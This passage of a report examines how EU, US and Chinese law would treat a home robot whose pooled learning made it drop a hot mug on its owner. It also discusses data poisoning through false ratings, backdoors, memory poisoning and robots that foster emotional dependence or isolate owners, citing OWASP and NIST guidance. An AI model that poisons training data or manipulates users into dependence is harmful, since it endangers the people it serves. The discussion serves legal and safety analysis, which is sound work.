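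Most home robots will probably never be high-risk under the Act. One way a robot can qualify is if it falls under a listed product law and needs an outside body's assessment before sale, and its AI is a safety component or the product itself. Radio equipment is on the list, and nearly every home robot has wifi. But under the July amendments, an outside assessment does not count if it is required only for reasons such as radio interference. Toys are also on the list, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes, so a talking robot for children could qualify if toy law required an outside assessment of it.

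The other way a product can be high-risk is by falling under a list of sensitive uses, which includes emotion recognition. A companion robot that infers its owner's mood from face or voice could therefore be high-risk from 2 December 2027. Concluding from a smile that the owner is happy counts as emotion recognition, while detecting the smile alone does not. Sony's aibo is a borderline case because it detects smiles and treats them as praise.

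Machinery used to be on the list of product laws too, and Margaret's robot might have qualified that way. The July amendments moved machinery to a separate list, so Article 15 no longer applies to it directly. Instead, the European Commission has to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Article 15 and the Act's duties on keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, which would be too late for Margaret's accident in October 2027. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace risks, points out that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

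Even a robot classed as high-risk may not have to meet the new requirements for years. If a maker sells one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. It is unclear from the amendments whether a year of pooled learning is a significant change of design. A maker would probably argue that it is not, and could point out that the Act does not treat learning the maker planned and documented as a substantial modification in high-risk systems that go through assessment.

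The amendments also treat a high-risk system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, including those on data poisoning, if it meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act. This presumably does not cover the duty on feedback loops, because that duty is in a separate paragraph of Article 15, on robustness.

### Machines that change their own behaviour

The Machinery Regulation would apply by the time Margaret buys her robot, but it may not cover the robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that already fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment laws, and gives washing machines with wifi as an example. A robot vacuum cleaner looks like one of these appliances. It is much less clear whether a humanoid that makes tea, folds laundry and carries shopping counts as one, and its maker would have a good reason to argue that it does.

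If the regulation applies, the maker's risk assessment must include hazards from the robot's intended evolution that are foreseeable at the time of sale. The maker must also prevent changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine makes while learning. A self-evolving machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times.

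The limit on task and space would not have helped Margaret, because handing her a mug was the robot's task and her hand was where the mug should go. The rule against hazardous changes is more useful. To comply, the maker could program the gripper to open only after a sensor detects that someone has taken the weight of the mug, and prevent training from changing this behaviour.

The regulation also requires safety-critical software and data to be protected against accidental and intentional corruption. This could cover poisoned weights on the robot. It is less clear whether it also covers the ratings on the maker's server that were used to train those weights.

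According to the European Parliament, an outside assessment is compulsory for safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A maker can avoid this requirement by keeping learning out of the safety functions, which is also sensible engineering. But then no outside body has to examine how the robot learns its other tasks, such as handing over tea.

If the maker has reason to believe that the robot no longer meets the requirements, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, and tell national authorities if there is a risk to people. Where the risks justify it, the maker must also test samples of products already on sale. These duties clearly make the maker responsible for the repair, but they do less to ensure that it notices a problem, because the regulation sets no schedule for retesting a robot whose model changes every month.

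The maker must also make it possible to log the versions of safety software installed after sale, and keep those logs for five years. Data on safety-related decisions made by software that performs safety functions must be kept for one year. Both kinds of record are only for showing an authority that the machine complies, so Margaret could not use these rules to demand a copy.

### Reports, updates and recalls

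If Margaret's robot is a household appliance, the General Product Safety Regulation covers many of the issues that more specific laws leave out. It already applies, and it requires makers to consider a product's learning functions. A maker that learns of a dangerous product or a serious accident must report it to the authorities. In a recall, it must offer owners a free remedy, normally a choice between at least two of repair, replacement and a refund. If the robots share a model, the quickest repair might be to return them all to an earlier version of it.

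The Cyber Resilience Act covers connected products and any cloud services from the maker that they can't work without. Since September 2026, makers have had to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products, including products already in use. From December 2027, makers will also have to supply free security updates, usually for at least five years. Where technically feasible, they must keep these separate from updates that add functions, and this separation would also make rollbacks safer.

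This law would do little for Margaret, because there was no attacker. If someone had taught the robots to let go early by submitting false ratings, the maker might have had to report it, because the Act defines a vulnerability broadly enough that a training process open to false ratings could count as one. However, the maker could not report the attack if it mistook the false ratings for real customer feedback.

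### Who pays in the European Union

Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, a maker can avoid paying compensation if the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. That would be a strong defence against Margaret's claim. It remains available for products put on the market up to 9 December 2026, so the owner of an identical robot that reached the market a few months earlier could have a much weaker case.

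The new directive largely removes this defence for pooled learning. A maker cannot rely on the product having been safe at first if the defect came from software, an update or a connected service under the maker's control. New weights that the maker trained and sent to the robot fit that description well. The directive's introductory text adds that a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

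Margaret has to prove her injury, the defect and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. That is difficult for someone who cannot inspect the model, so a court can order the maker to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the maker refuses. The court also presumes a defect if the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. A breach of the Machinery Regulation could therefore help her claim, even though the regulation itself provides no compensation. If the maker has no base in the EU, she can claim against the importer.

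The maker would owe Margaret just as much if a stranger had poisoned the ratings, because a third party's contribution does not reduce the maker's liability. The maker could then try to recover the money from the attacker. But if Margaret had deliberately trained the robot to throw mugs, the court could reduce her compensation or refuse it.

One remaining defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Under the new directive, this includes knowledge available throughout the period in which the maker controlled the product, not just on the day of sale. Given how much researchers have published on poisoning and drift, a maker would struggle to use this defence in 2027. Some countries may not allow it.

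The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. An owner whose robot had gradually talked her out of seeing her friends would probably need a diagnosis to claim compensation, since loneliness alone would not be enough.

### United States

The United States has no federal law written for products that keep learning, so Margaret would have to rely on older laws. Federal product safety law requires a company to report within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a defect that could create a substantial hazard. A series of burns from the same handover could meet that test. But the law does not require the company to test every new version of a model for such defects.

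The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it could pursue a maker that trained on conversations after promising not to, or advertised a safety check it did not carry out. Its remedies can affect the model itself. In a 2022 settlement over a weight-loss app for children, the company formerly called Weight Watchers had to destroy any algorithms derived from data it had collected improperly. A robot maker could comply with such an order only if it had kept records of which data each model was trained on.

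The federal children's privacy rule covers children under 13. Under amendments that companies had to follow by 22 April 2026, a maker needs separate parental consent before it gives a child's data to another company for purposes the service does not need. The FTC has named AI training as one such purpose. The maker also may not keep the data indefinitely. But the rule does not stop a robot from learning something harmful from data the maker obtained lawfully.

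State law mostly governs compensation, and the timing of the defect is again a problem. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, defines a defective product as one that was defective at the time of sale. Margaret's lawyer could argue that the robot was already defective in February, because its design let praise override a safe handover, or that the maker was negligent in releasing the summer update. Many states require makers to warn customers about dangers discovered after a sale, but the *Restatement* recognises a duty to recall only if the government orders a recall or the maker starts one and handles it badly.

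Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed. Margaret's case is easier because the robot is a physical object, although its maker could argue that the model on its server is a service.

Some US states have laws on AI companions. California's, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children to take breaks. It exempts simple voice assistants, but a robot that builds a relationship with its owner could be covered. The law regulates what the companion does in conversation but doesn't restrict what data the maker uses to train it.

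### China's proposals for humanoids

On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry announced that it would seek comments on a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴* (2026) explains that the consultation, which closes on 9 December, covers the plan to write the standard, not a finished text. The ministry proposed nine mandatory standards in total and allowed 18 months for each, according to 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026). If work began at once, they would be due in mid-2028.

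The plan is mostly about emotional features and privacy. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that the plan would limit emotional companionship and bar robots from encouraging dependence. Users could switch off a robot's emotional mode with one touch, and would have to confirm any intimate physical contact in advance. Makers would have to get informed consent to handle data, delete it within set time limits, and make sure everything on a scrapped robot is irreversibly erased.

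*我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, lists algorithms among the subjects of China's planned standard for the ethical design of humanoid robots, but does not mention learning after sale, training on users' data or poisoning. Wiping a scrapped robot would leave the shared model unchanged. It is also unclear whether switching off the emotional mode would stop the robot from collecting emotional reactions for training.

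Guidelines that China's science ministry published two days earlier are more relevant to learning. According to Independent en Español's *China propone una normativa para evitar que la gente se enamore*, developers should not treat longer use or a stronger emotional bond as signs of success. A maker that followed this advice could not reward its model for keeping lonely owners talking, but could probably still reward it for making tea quickly. China also has rules on AI companions, in force since July 2026, that ban the use of emotional manipulation to foster dependence. According to Geo News' *China drafts strict regulations for AI services that engage users emotionally* (2025), the draft of those rules would have made providers responsible for safety throughout a product's life.

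Another draft would give every robot a unique code containing its maker, product, sequence number and other information, according to IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码”* (2026). The code would help the authorities find every robot of an affected type. To find those with the faulty handover, they would also need to know which version of the model each robot was running, and the version can change every month while the code stays the same.

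None of these proposals, as reported, settles who would pay for Margaret's burn. Under both China's existing Product Quality Law and the EU's 1985 directive, a maker can escape liability if the defect did not exist when the product entered circulation. China's Civil Code partly makes up for this. It requires makers who discover a defect later to warn customers or recall the product, and makes them liable for any further harm if they don't. More rules may follow, since the industry ministry has proposed at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, including some on safety governance, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

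### Guidance without legal force

Technical guidance is more detailed than these laws, but most of it is about attackers. The software security foundation OWASP, which lists memory poisoning among the ten main risks for AI agents, advises developers to check entries before storing them, keep sessions separate, control who can write to memory and save snapshots. These measures would help against a visitor who planted a note about the back door, but would not have prevented the faulty handover, because it came from the weights.

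The US standards agency, NIST, published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in 2025. It distinguishes poisoning that makes a model generally worse, poisoning aimed at particular inputs, and backdoors. It also covers direct tampering with the weights and false updates in federated learning. A maker could use it as a checklist for the attacks in earlier sections, but it does not cover drift caused by honest owners who praise fast service. The survey of robot safety by Li and colleagues comes closer to covering such drift. Its "cascading failure" category includes robots that gradually undermine their own safe behaviour as they evolve.

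ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, is more relevant to Margaret's injury because it treats incorrect autonomous decisions as a hazard whether or not anyone caused them deliberately. The 2014 edition predates fleets that retrain a shared model on data from customers' homes, but a maker can still apply the same kind of safety test to every new version of its model. In Margaret's case, the maker could have had the updated robot hand a full mug to a test dummy with a weak grip a few hundred times before sending the new weights to customers' robots.
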